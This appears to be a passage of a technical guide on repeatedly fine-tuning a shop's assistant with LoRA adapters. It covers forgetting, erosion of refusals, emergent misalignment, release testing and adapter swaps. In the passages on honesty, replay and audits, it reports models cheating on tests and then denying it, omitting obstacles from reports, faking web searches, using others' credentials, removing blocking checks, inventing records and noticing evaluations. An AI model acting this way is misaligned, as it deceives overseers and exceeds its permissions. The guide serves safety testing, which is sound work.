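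In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why reinforcement learning might preserve old skills better than supervised training. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly in a short form 30% of the time, correctly in a long form 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can multiply the probability of each correct form by 2.5, giving 75% short and 25% long. If staff write only long answers, supervised training on them raises the long form from 10% to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the supervised one has moved further from where it started.

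KL divergence measures this distance. In the version used in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, it is the average, over the new model's answers, of

log(new probability / old probability)

which is log 2.5 = 0.92 in the first case and log 10 = 2.30 in the second. The researchers found that KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well. In the toy experiment, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't the only way to stay close.

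Later results weaken the case for reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues repeated the general-knowledge experiment with different settings and found that supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting in models trained on a varied sequence of image-and-text tasks. Common methods limit how much the model's behaviour changes on the current task, but they don't stop it from changing on earlier ones.

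On-policy training may still be easier to get right. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) adapts it for cases where a team has good example answers but no scores. The model writes its own answer and is trained toward the word choices of a slowly updated copy that is given the example. In a comparison by Joshi and colleagues, this method tolerated a wider range of learning rates than supervised fine-tuning. On legal exam questions, it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The two were about equal on science and tool use. Tolerating more learning rates would help a team that retrains automatically every week, because it won't have time to search for the best settings in every round.

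### When to change the prompt instead

Before training on an error, the shop can put the correction into the prompt and rerun the conversations that failed. If the assistant now gets them right, it already has the skill and may not need new weights. The same test is useful when an adapter seems to have forgotten something. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a carefully chosen prompt brought back a lost ability.

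A prompt change is most attractive when the model is already good at the task. After Software Wrighter Lab trained a model on 44 examples of seven failure patterns, the model failed at least four tasks it had previously passed. The lab concludes that LoRA can't improve a capable model on tasks it already handles reasonably well. Thirty tasks are too few to establish such a general rule, but CaLLM's results are consistent with it. Training raised accuracy from 35% to 81% on science questions, where the untrained model was weak. On 19 dialogue tasks that already suited the model, no training method outperformed the untrained model.

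Rules in a prompt can also interfere with one another, so the shop should test a new prompt as it would a new adapter. Some errors persist however clearly the prompt explains them. Suppose the assistant miscalculates refunds on discounted orders. If adding the formula to the prompt fixes 19 of 20 failed cases, the shop can skip training. If it fixes only three, the other 17 are better candidates for training, unless giving the assistant a calculator would solve the problem.

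## How safety behaviour erodes over successive rounds

A new adapter can damage a model's old skills, including refusing harmful requests. The shop would see little sign of this in its logs, because customers rarely ask a shop assistant for help with malware. The damage can occur even without harmful training data, as it did with the Absolute Zero models.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to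 16.1% for Llama, where they had updated all the weights. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

Safety behaviour erodes partly because safety training changes so little of the model. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which safety training altered the weights only slightly, just enough to steer harmful requests towards a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists related explanations: safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the weights, and the far larger body of pre-training data may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

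The new data also contains no examples that would preserve the model's refusals. Suppose one change to the weights slightly improves answers about parcels and halves the chance of refusing a request for malware. Training on parcel questions will make that change, because the drop in refusals doesn't increase the training loss.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined the internal activity of models that had lost their refusals this way. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the retrained one, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Starting every answer with words such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7%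 to 34.9% in another. The retrained models apparently still detect harmful requests, but this no longer reliably leads to a refusal.

Another experiment compared full fine-tuning with a rank-32 adapter, using five passes through Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
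|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with 10,000 extra safety examples first | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| The same, with 10,000 extra safety examples first | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

An adapter protects refusals well when the dataset is tiny. With 5,000 examples, which is one week's data for the shop, Llama lost much of that protection and Qwen lost less. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the decline.

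The same study found that refusals are easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, but those benchmarks tested knowledge and reading, so they can fail to detect that a model has started refusing harmless requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones. If the assistant wrongly refuses to explain how to store a kitchen knife, the shop should train it on the correction together with examples of requests it should still refuse.

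### SafeAnchor: five subjects in a row

Each of those experiments trained a model on harmless data once. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in sequence, with 5,000 examples and three passes for each. The paper's safety score averages three percentages, which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthfully it answers questions that invite common misconceptions, and how free its answers are of social bias.

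| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With plain LoRA, each round removed between 14% and 29% of the remaining score. The order of the subjects made little difference. The final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 for all six possible orders of medicine, law and programming.

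Mixing in safety data slowed the decline but did not stop it. In an earlier single-round test by Qi and colleagues, adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 500.

SafeAnchor protects the model more directly, in five steps:

1. Find the weight directions that matter for safety. The system takes 500 examples of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each one, it computes the gradient g, which shows how a small change in each adapter weight would affect the probability of the right answer. It then averages the products ggᵀ into a table called the Fisher information matrix. The leading directions of this matrix are those in which a small change affects the safety examples most. About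 eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total.
2. Remove those directions from each update. If the columns of V are the safety directions and g is now the gradient for the new subject, training uses g − V(Vᵀg) instead of g. In layers that matter less for safety, the system lets part of the removed component back in, so that the model can still learn.
3. Penalise changes in the model's word probabilities on the safety examples, compared with the version from the round before.
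4. Test the model on 200 harmful requests after each subject. If its refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original rate, train it for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject.
5. Find the safety directions again in the changed model and combine them with the old ones before the next round.

A case with two weights shows how the removal works. Let the safety direction be (0.6, 0.8) and the planned update (1, 2). The update's component along the safety direction is

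0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component in the safety direction. The adapter can still learn from what remains. In a real layer with 131,072 adapter weights, removing eight directions leaves almost all the others available for learning.

This removal accounts for most of the benefit, raising the safety score after three subjects from about 44 to 82.4. The penalty added 1.3 points, and the test with extra training added another 1.5. SafeAnchor takes about 1.3 times as long as plain LoRA and scored slightly lower on the new subjects (61.4 against 62.7).

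SafeAnchor still loses about two points a round. At that rate, it would lose 51 points over half a year of weekly rounds, though five rounds are too few to predict so far ahead. The test in step 4 should limit the loss of refusals because it compares each version with the original model. However, it doesn't check truthfulness or bias, and the penalty in step 3 compares each version only with the one before, so small changes can add up.

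Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The appendix sets the threshold for extra training at 86.83, which is 95% of the starting score of 91.4. According to the appendix, all five runs were above that threshold after the programming round, once two of them had received extra training, yet their average score is 85.2. The starting score also looks high. Even with perfect refusals and no bias, an average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 38% to 50% on the same truthfulness test for newer models after fine-tuning. Guo, Wu and Yiu may have scored the test differently, but they don't report the three component scores. The steady decline under plain LoRA is more believable than its exact size, because other researchers have found large losses after a single round.

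It is also unclear how far the result applies to the shop. Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, and the only other model in the study, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is about as old. Mistral's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over three subjects. Moving from medicine to law probably changes a model more than a second week of refund questions does. Weekly error correction could therefore do less damage per round, but it involves far more rounds, and SafeAnchor hasn't been tested over 50 of them.

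A fresh adapter trained on all the examples so far would start with the base model's refusals intact. But in tests by Guo, Chen and colleagues, models fine-tuned with LoRA lost more of their refusal behaviour as the number of examples grew.

### Choosing the data, replaying refusals or repairing the adapter

A team can also try to protect refusals without searching for safety directions. Bach and colleagues leave out the training examples that seem to do the most damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods developed to prevent ordinary forgetting. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects the adapter after training. The studies use different models and tests, so the last column of the table shows only how much each method improved on its own starting point.

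| Method | What it needs | Rounds in sequence | Harmful requests answered: plain LoRA → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting examples by gradient | 51% more computation | 4 | 17–44% → 6–18% |
| Replaying refusals with stored outputs | Safety examples equal to 5% of the new data | 1 | 6–66% → 0.5–0.7% |
| CSULoRA | The model's weights from before safety training | 1 | 49–61% → 1–2% |

Bach and colleagues select training examples by the size of their gradients. A large gradient means that the model's current answer is far from the one in the data, so learning the example requires a big change. From each batch, their method keeps the 20% of examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. They tested it with rank-32 adapters on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced the share of harmful requests answered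 from 36.7% to 10.2%. Keeping a random 20% reduced it only to 31.1%, so using less data explains little of the improvement. These figures are averages over the four rounds, so they don't show whether safety was still eroding at the end.

The method needs no safety examples, but it is poorly suited to error correction. The shop collects conversations in which the assistant's answer was wrong, which are the examples most likely to have large gradients. Filtering them out would protect refusals partly by leaving the errors uncorrected.

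Guo, Chen and colleagues tried a related filter, keeping the 100 ordinary examples whose gradients were least similar in direction to those of harmful data. After they trained all of Llama's weights on these examples, the model answered 52.7% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Careful selection can reduce the loss of safety, but even ordinary harmless examples can cause it.

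The best method overall in Alssum and colleagues' comparison is a form of replay. Before training on the new task, the system stores a few hundred harmful requests together with the raw scores that the safe model gives to each possible next word. Training then minimises

error on the new examples + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

where λ sets how much the second part counts. An ordinary safety example shows only the right answer, whereas the stored scores also record how strongly the safe model preferred it to the alternatives. After maths training, Llama-2-7B answered 0.5% of harmful requests with this method and 66.0% with plain LoRA. Its maths accuracy was 22.0% instead of 24.8%.

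The shop could easily use this method, because it can unload the adapter at any time and record the base model's scores. Those scores would be a fixed reference, whichever adapter was live. However, Alssum and colleagues tested only one task after safety training, so their results don't show whether the protection lasts over many rounds.

The method also increased needless refusals. In a test where a tenth of the maths training data was harmful, the protected model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for plain LoRA. With another method, which keeps the model's internal activity close to the safe model's, the rate was only 3.0%. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, the model trained with this second method answered 55.6% of harmful requests. A shop worried about sabotage by customers may therefore prefer some extra refusals.

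CSULoRA works on a finished adapter file. It subtracts the model's weights before safety training from those afterwards and treats the main directions of the difference as safe. Since the model usually learns to follow instructions in the same phase, these directions are only a rough guide to safety. CSULoRA keeps the part of the adapter that lies within them and shrinks each remaining part by a factor of

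1/(1 + E/R)

E is the size of that part (the sum of its squared entries), and R is the size of the safe part plus 5% of the size of the whole adapter. If the safe part has size 10 and a single remaining part has size 40, R is 12.5 and the factor is about 0.24. If the remaining part has size 5 instead, the factor is about 0.68. The method shrinks an adapter most when the adapter has moved mainly in directions that safety training didn't use.

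Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA on adapters whose training data contained 5% unsafe examples, because they found that harmless data alone weakened safety inconsistently, and not always by much. Their experiment is therefore more relevant to poisoned logs than to clean ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, plain LoRA raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2.7% to 60.6%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 1.7%. Llama kept about 60% of its gain in instruction following with CSULoRA, and Gemma-3-4B kept all of its gain.

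Their comparison also shows how much such results depend on the model and the test. Das and colleagues reported that their method, which penalises changes in safety-relevant directions during training, cut the loss of alignment by up to half. In this comparison, it did worse than plain LoRA on Llama, at 71.5%, and no better on Gemma. Safe LoRA, an older repair method, left 62.1% on Llama but only 4.0% on Gemma. The shop should therefore test any of these methods on its own model before relying on it.

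### Emergent misalignment

Bad training data can weaken refusals, and it can also cause harmful behaviour outside the subject of the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write code with security holes also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from lost refusals, where a model complies with harmful requests more often. A model with emergent misalignment may give harmful advice to a person who asked an innocent question.

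Later work by Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice instead of code. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), their data has 7,049 answers that recommend harmful actions and a matching set of good advice. The effect also appears with a single rank-1 adapter, so keeping the shop's adapter small would not rule it out.

One leading explanation is that fine-tuning can make a model more like a character it learned from its pre-training text. A model can fit thousands of bad medical answers by learning each mistake, or by becoming more like the sort of character who gives bad advice. The second change also affects answers about money or relationships. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such training strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation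 and sarcasm in four open models. Strengthening single features by hand made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models almost restored normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason the effect spreads so widely as an open question.

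Logged errors can enter the training data uncorrected. If a customer points out a mistake and the assistant then gives the right answer, a team that trains on every assistant message in that conversation also trains on the mistake. The data can also include wrong answers that customers believed.

A small share of errors in the training data may be enough to change a model internally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an internal "toxic persona" feature became more active when as little as 5% of the code or health data was incorrect. For the shop, 5% would be 250 of its 5,000 weekly examples. The increase in internal activity doesn't mean that the model's behaviour visibly changes at 5%. A wrong delivery date is also a much milder error than dangerous medical advice, and may not suggest a bad character at all.

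Studies disagree about how often emergent misalignment happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In most cases the models learned the intended task first and became misaligned later, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. Both findings can be right, because stopping early usually makes a model fit its training data a little less closely, which matters little if the data contains errors.

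The evidence is less clear for repeated rounds of training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A team that repairs a bad adapter with a few good examples should therefore check that the answers have improved and not just become shorter or longer.

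Protection during training can also help. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods, and mixing in selected safety examples gave the best overall result. The selection favours examples to which a well-behaved model assigns a much higher probability than a misaligned one does. These examples counteract the unwanted change most strongly, whereas both models might answer a random safety example the same way.

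To test whether uncorrected errors affect its assistant, the shop could train two adapters on the same conversations, one with the original answers and one with corrected answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses similar matched controls and also measures changes in ability and refusals. If both adapters give worse advice on unrelated subjects, the training itself is probably the cause. If only the one trained on the original answers does, the shop has good reason to remove the errors from its data.

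## Testing a new adapter before it goes live

A faulty adapter harms nobody until the shop loads it. The release test gives the shop a chance to catch problems from the earlier steps, such as one-sided error logs or lost refusals. Quick checks come first, and only the last check exposes customers to the adapter.

### From old errors to honesty

The shop starts by rerunning the conversations it has just trained on. If the assistant still refuses returns of opened headphones, the training didn't work and there is no point in testing further. A pass proves little, because the adapter may have memorised the corrections.

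New variants of the same errors, with different customers, products and wording, show whether the assistant has learned the rule. About half should have the opposite right answer, such as opened earplugs, which the shop doesn't take back, because an adapter that accepts every return would get all the others right. Variants cover only the situations that somebody thought of, but tests based on real errors seem useful. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote adversarial tests based on the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

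To check that the assistant has kept its old skills, the shop needs a fixed set of questions, with a separate minimum score for each skill. If 3% of the questions are in Spanish, the assistant could lose its Spanish completely and the overall score would fall by at most three points. The test also can't detect the loss of a skill it doesn't cover.

The safety test needs harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and attempts to talk the assistant out of a refusal. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, such attempts worked better on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models during testing, and the company adjusted what the models refuse. A good score is evidence of safety only against the kinds of attack in the test.

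The shop can test honesty by creating situations in which the truth is unwelcome. For example, a tester could disable the refund tool and check whether the assistant admits that the refund failed. Honesty deserves its own score because other alignment tests can miss problems with it. The two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

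Asking the assistant whether it was honest is a poor substitute for checking the records, though records can settle only factual claims. The UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated on some. When the institute asked about it afterwards, the models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

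### Replaying old conversations, then going live

The shop can next find out how the new adapter would have handled last month's customers. OpenAI tested this method on its GPT-5 models, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The researchers used these counts as forecasts and compared them with what happened after release.

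Replay was good at predicting large changes. In 13 cases, a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a test of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in seven. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. A weekly adapter should usually change a model less than a new GPT release does, so last week's error rates may often be the best forecast, and replay is most useful for the occasional adapter that changes the model a lot.

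The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real service. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The shop should therefore replay conversations with the same prompt, tools and settings that customers will get.

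Replay also misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Because the old adapter wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, replay also can't show how customers will react to the new one.

Only live traffic can show that, so the last test gives the new adapter to a small share of customers. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, 2% of them lead to a complaint, and the new adapter raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the shop needs about 2,400 conversations with the new adapter. If 5% of customers get it, that takes two weeks, but the next adapter is due after one week. The shop has to include more customers, release less often or settle for detecting only bigger problems. Customers also don't complain about faults they like, so this test would miss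 those faults, as OpenAI's live trial of GPT-4o missed the model's flattery.

### Five percent worse, ten times over

Each test needs a pass mark. A team might allow each version to be up to 5% worse than the one before, since scores vary and an important correction may be worth a small loss elsewhere. If every version uses the whole allowance, then after ten rounds the score is

0.95^10 = 0.599

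or about 60% of what it was, although every release followed the rule.

The shop should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference version, as SafeAnchor does when it tests refusals after each subject. If no version may be more than 5% worse than the reference, the total loss can't exceed 5%, however many rounds there are.

The comparison with the previous version is still worth keeping. If the reference scored 80% and the assistant has since improved to 92%, an adapter that takes it back to 80% would pass the comparison with the reference despite undoing all the progress.

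When the shop changes a policy, it should correct the affected test cases and leave the reference version alone. Replacing the reference with the latest version every quarter would bring back the old problem, only more slowly, because a 5% loss each quarter compounds to 18.5% a year.

### How many prompts a test needs

A pass mark is useful only if the test can measure small differences. Suppose the old version correctly refuses 95% of harmful requests and the new one 94%. The shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual formula gives the number of prompts for each version:

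n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual results vary, and the 0.01 is the difference the shop wants to detect. Because this difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts per version |
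|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 95% and 92% | 1,060 |
| 95% and 94% | 8,150 |
| 95% and 94.75% | 122,000 |

With 200 prompts, the standard error of a single score is 1.5 points, and that of the difference between two versions is 2.3 points. A real fall of one point would be too small to detect reliably, and even a fall from 95% to 92% would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. A rule that releases any adapter "not significantly worse" than the last one therefore makes a worse adapter more likely to pass when the test has fewer prompts. It is safer to release an adapter only if the results rule out a loss larger than some margin, because a team with too few prompts then has to collect more.

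Statisticians have known these methods for decades, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to apply them to language models. Many developers still publish scores without error bars. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, re-examined a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

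The test needs fewer prompts when both versions get the same ones, because a prompt that both get right adds no noise to the comparison. If the new version alone fails on 2% of the prompts and the old version alone fails on 1%, the shop needs about 2,350 prompts instead of 8,150.

Paraphrases make a test look bigger than it is. If the shop writes 815 prompts and has a model reword each one to get ten versions, it has 8,150 prompts. But if results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only

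8,150 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1,480

independent prompts.

### Many tests over many rounds

A release test with 20 separate scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will wrongly flag at least one in

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

of rounds in which nothing has got worse, if the scores are independent. Over a year of weekly rounds, the shop would get about 52 false alarms. Its staff might start to ignore them.

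The shop can lower the false alarm rate of each score to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false alarm in a round back to about 5%. Telling 95% from 94% then takes about 15,500 prompts. Alternatively, it can repeat every failed test on fresh prompts and block the adapter only if it fails again. That also gives a false alarm rate of about 0.25% per score, but the chance of catching a real one-point fall drops from 80% to 64%. It makes sense to devote the most prompts to a few serious matters, such as refusals and false claims about refunds, and to use the other scores mainly to decide what staff should look at.

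Repeated attempts make it more likely that a worse adapter will pass. If the test has 80% power to detect a one-point drop, an adapter that is one point worse has a 20% chance of passing. If the team responds to each failure by training again with slightly different settings, and every new adapter is just as bad, the chance that at least one of five will pass is 67%. The team should record every attempt and, once an adapter passes, test it again on prompts that weren't used to test any of the earlier ones.

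### How tests wear out

Even a large test becomes less informative with use, because test cases can easily get into the training data through the error log. Suppose the assistant fails 100 of 1,000 test cases, and each week somebody adds half of the remaining failures to the training data. If each new adapter memorises the added cases, the score rises from 90% to 98.75% in three rounds, while customers with new questions still get a wrong answer 10% of the time.

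Training and test data can overlap by accident. A single fault, such as a skipped identity check, can produce thousands of nearly identical conversations, and a random split will put some of them in the training data and others in the test. The shop can prevent this by keeping all the conversations from each fault together in one set or the other. It should also label its test runs in the logs so that its error-detection software ignores them.

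Reserving faults for testing leaves the shop with less training data, and the newest faults are the most useful for both training and testing. The shop could reserve every fifth fault for testing, then release these faults for training after a few months and replace them with newer ones.

Developers can make a test's scores misleading by using it to choose among adapters, even if no test cases leak into the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 adapters with different settings, each with a true refusal rate of 95% on harmful requests, and picks the one with the best score on 200 prompts. By luck alone, the winner will score about 97.6% on average. On new prompts, it will score about 95%.

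### When the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own sessions came from tests or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of sessions from conventional tests, depending on the type of test. Many of these tests were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

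Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

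Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for awareness of being tested that the model may not state. A judge model concluded that such awareness had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

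OpenAI found that models can behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually worry about. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases and real sessions were only roughly comparable, and six models are a small sample.

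OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Comparing two versions of an adapter can therefore be more informative than either score alone. The comparison works best if both versions are equally likely to notice the test, but training can change that likelihood. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning went on. A new adapter trained with reinforcement learning might score differently from the last one only because it recognises more tests.

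Real conversations make better test material. When Williams and colleagues replayed them, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% as tests, about the same as in live use. Tool responses are harder to imitate. In a separate experiment with programming sessions, one language model simulated the tools and another tried to distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. At first the simulation fooled the second model only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original session, the matching version of the code and records of past tool responses, among other things. For the shop, the equivalent would be a copy of its order database from the day of the conversation.

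### Measuring drift over months

Slow drift becomes much easier to detect as it adds up. If the refusal rate falls by 0.25 points a round, the shop would need 122,000 prompts per version to detect the drop after one round. After twelve rounds the drop is three points, and 1,060 prompts per version are enough.

The shop keeps a sealed test set of about 1,100 prompts away from everyone who trains adapters, and runs it four times a year on the current version and the reference version. The team gets only the scores. If someone reads the failures to find out what went wrong, the shop has to replace those prompts because they are no longer secret.

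Regular audits of random live conversations cover what customers are asking now, whereas a sealed set gradually goes out of date. But a change in the audit results may have nothing to do with the adapter. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although prompt changes may explain part of this. The staff who read the conversations can also become stricter or more lenient. To check for this, the shop can mix in some conversations from a year ago without telling the staff which ones are old.

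If the shop reloads the old adapters and runs the same prompts on every version, changes in its customers won't affect the comparison. The shop should first run the reference version twice, since a model doesn't always give the same answer. If the two reference runs lead to different decisions on 3% of the prompts, and the current version differs from the reference on 9%, most of that difference is probably real. Staff can then read the answers that changed, which can reveal drift nobody thought to test for, such as answers that get longer every month. They still have to decide whether each change is an improvement.

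OpenAI has published the most detailed recent examples of this kind of monitoring, though for new versions of whole models. It runs the same tests on each version and has different models continue the same real conversations. Its study of these replays covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. An automated search of the replayed answers would have found calculator hacking, a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, before that model reached users. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during that period.

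OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which adjust the task based on how the model responds. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI adds a test for it. The shop could do the same, but it would also need to run each new test on the reference version to find out whether the fault is new or was there from the start.

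## Swapping adapters in a running service and rolling them back

Swapping in an adapter that has passed the release test can take milliseconds, and so can rolling back to the old one. But a careless swap can leave customers with the wrong version, and some effects of a bad adapter remain after it is removed.

### One base model, many adapters

LoRA's inventors suggested switching adapters by subtracting one from the base model's weights and adding the next. A server can then apply only one adapter at a time. Two systems from late 2023 removed this limit by keeping the adapters separate. If x is the signal entering a weight matrix, the output is

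(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The first part uses the same W for every customer, so the server can calculate it for many requests at once. The server then adds the much smaller second part, using whichever adapter each request needs.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept thousands of adapters in a server's main memory and copied them to the graphics processor as requests came in. It handled up to four times as much work as vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, which had only basic adapter support at the time. In *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023), copying an adapter to the processor took about 2 milliseconds, while generating one token took around 30.

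vLLM now supports this way of working itself. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, each request names the adapter it wants, and the operator can load and remove adapters while the server runs. For services with many servers, software from NVIDIA sends each request to a server that already holds the right adapter.

The shop can therefore have versions 11 and 12 of its assistant live at the same time. To swap between them, it mainly changes the name its software puts in each request.

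### A swap, step by step

To replace version 11 with version 12, the shop would:

1. Load version 12 on every server under a new name.
2. Send each server a few fixed prompts and compare the answers with those from the release test.
3. Start new conversations on version 12, at first for a small share of customers.
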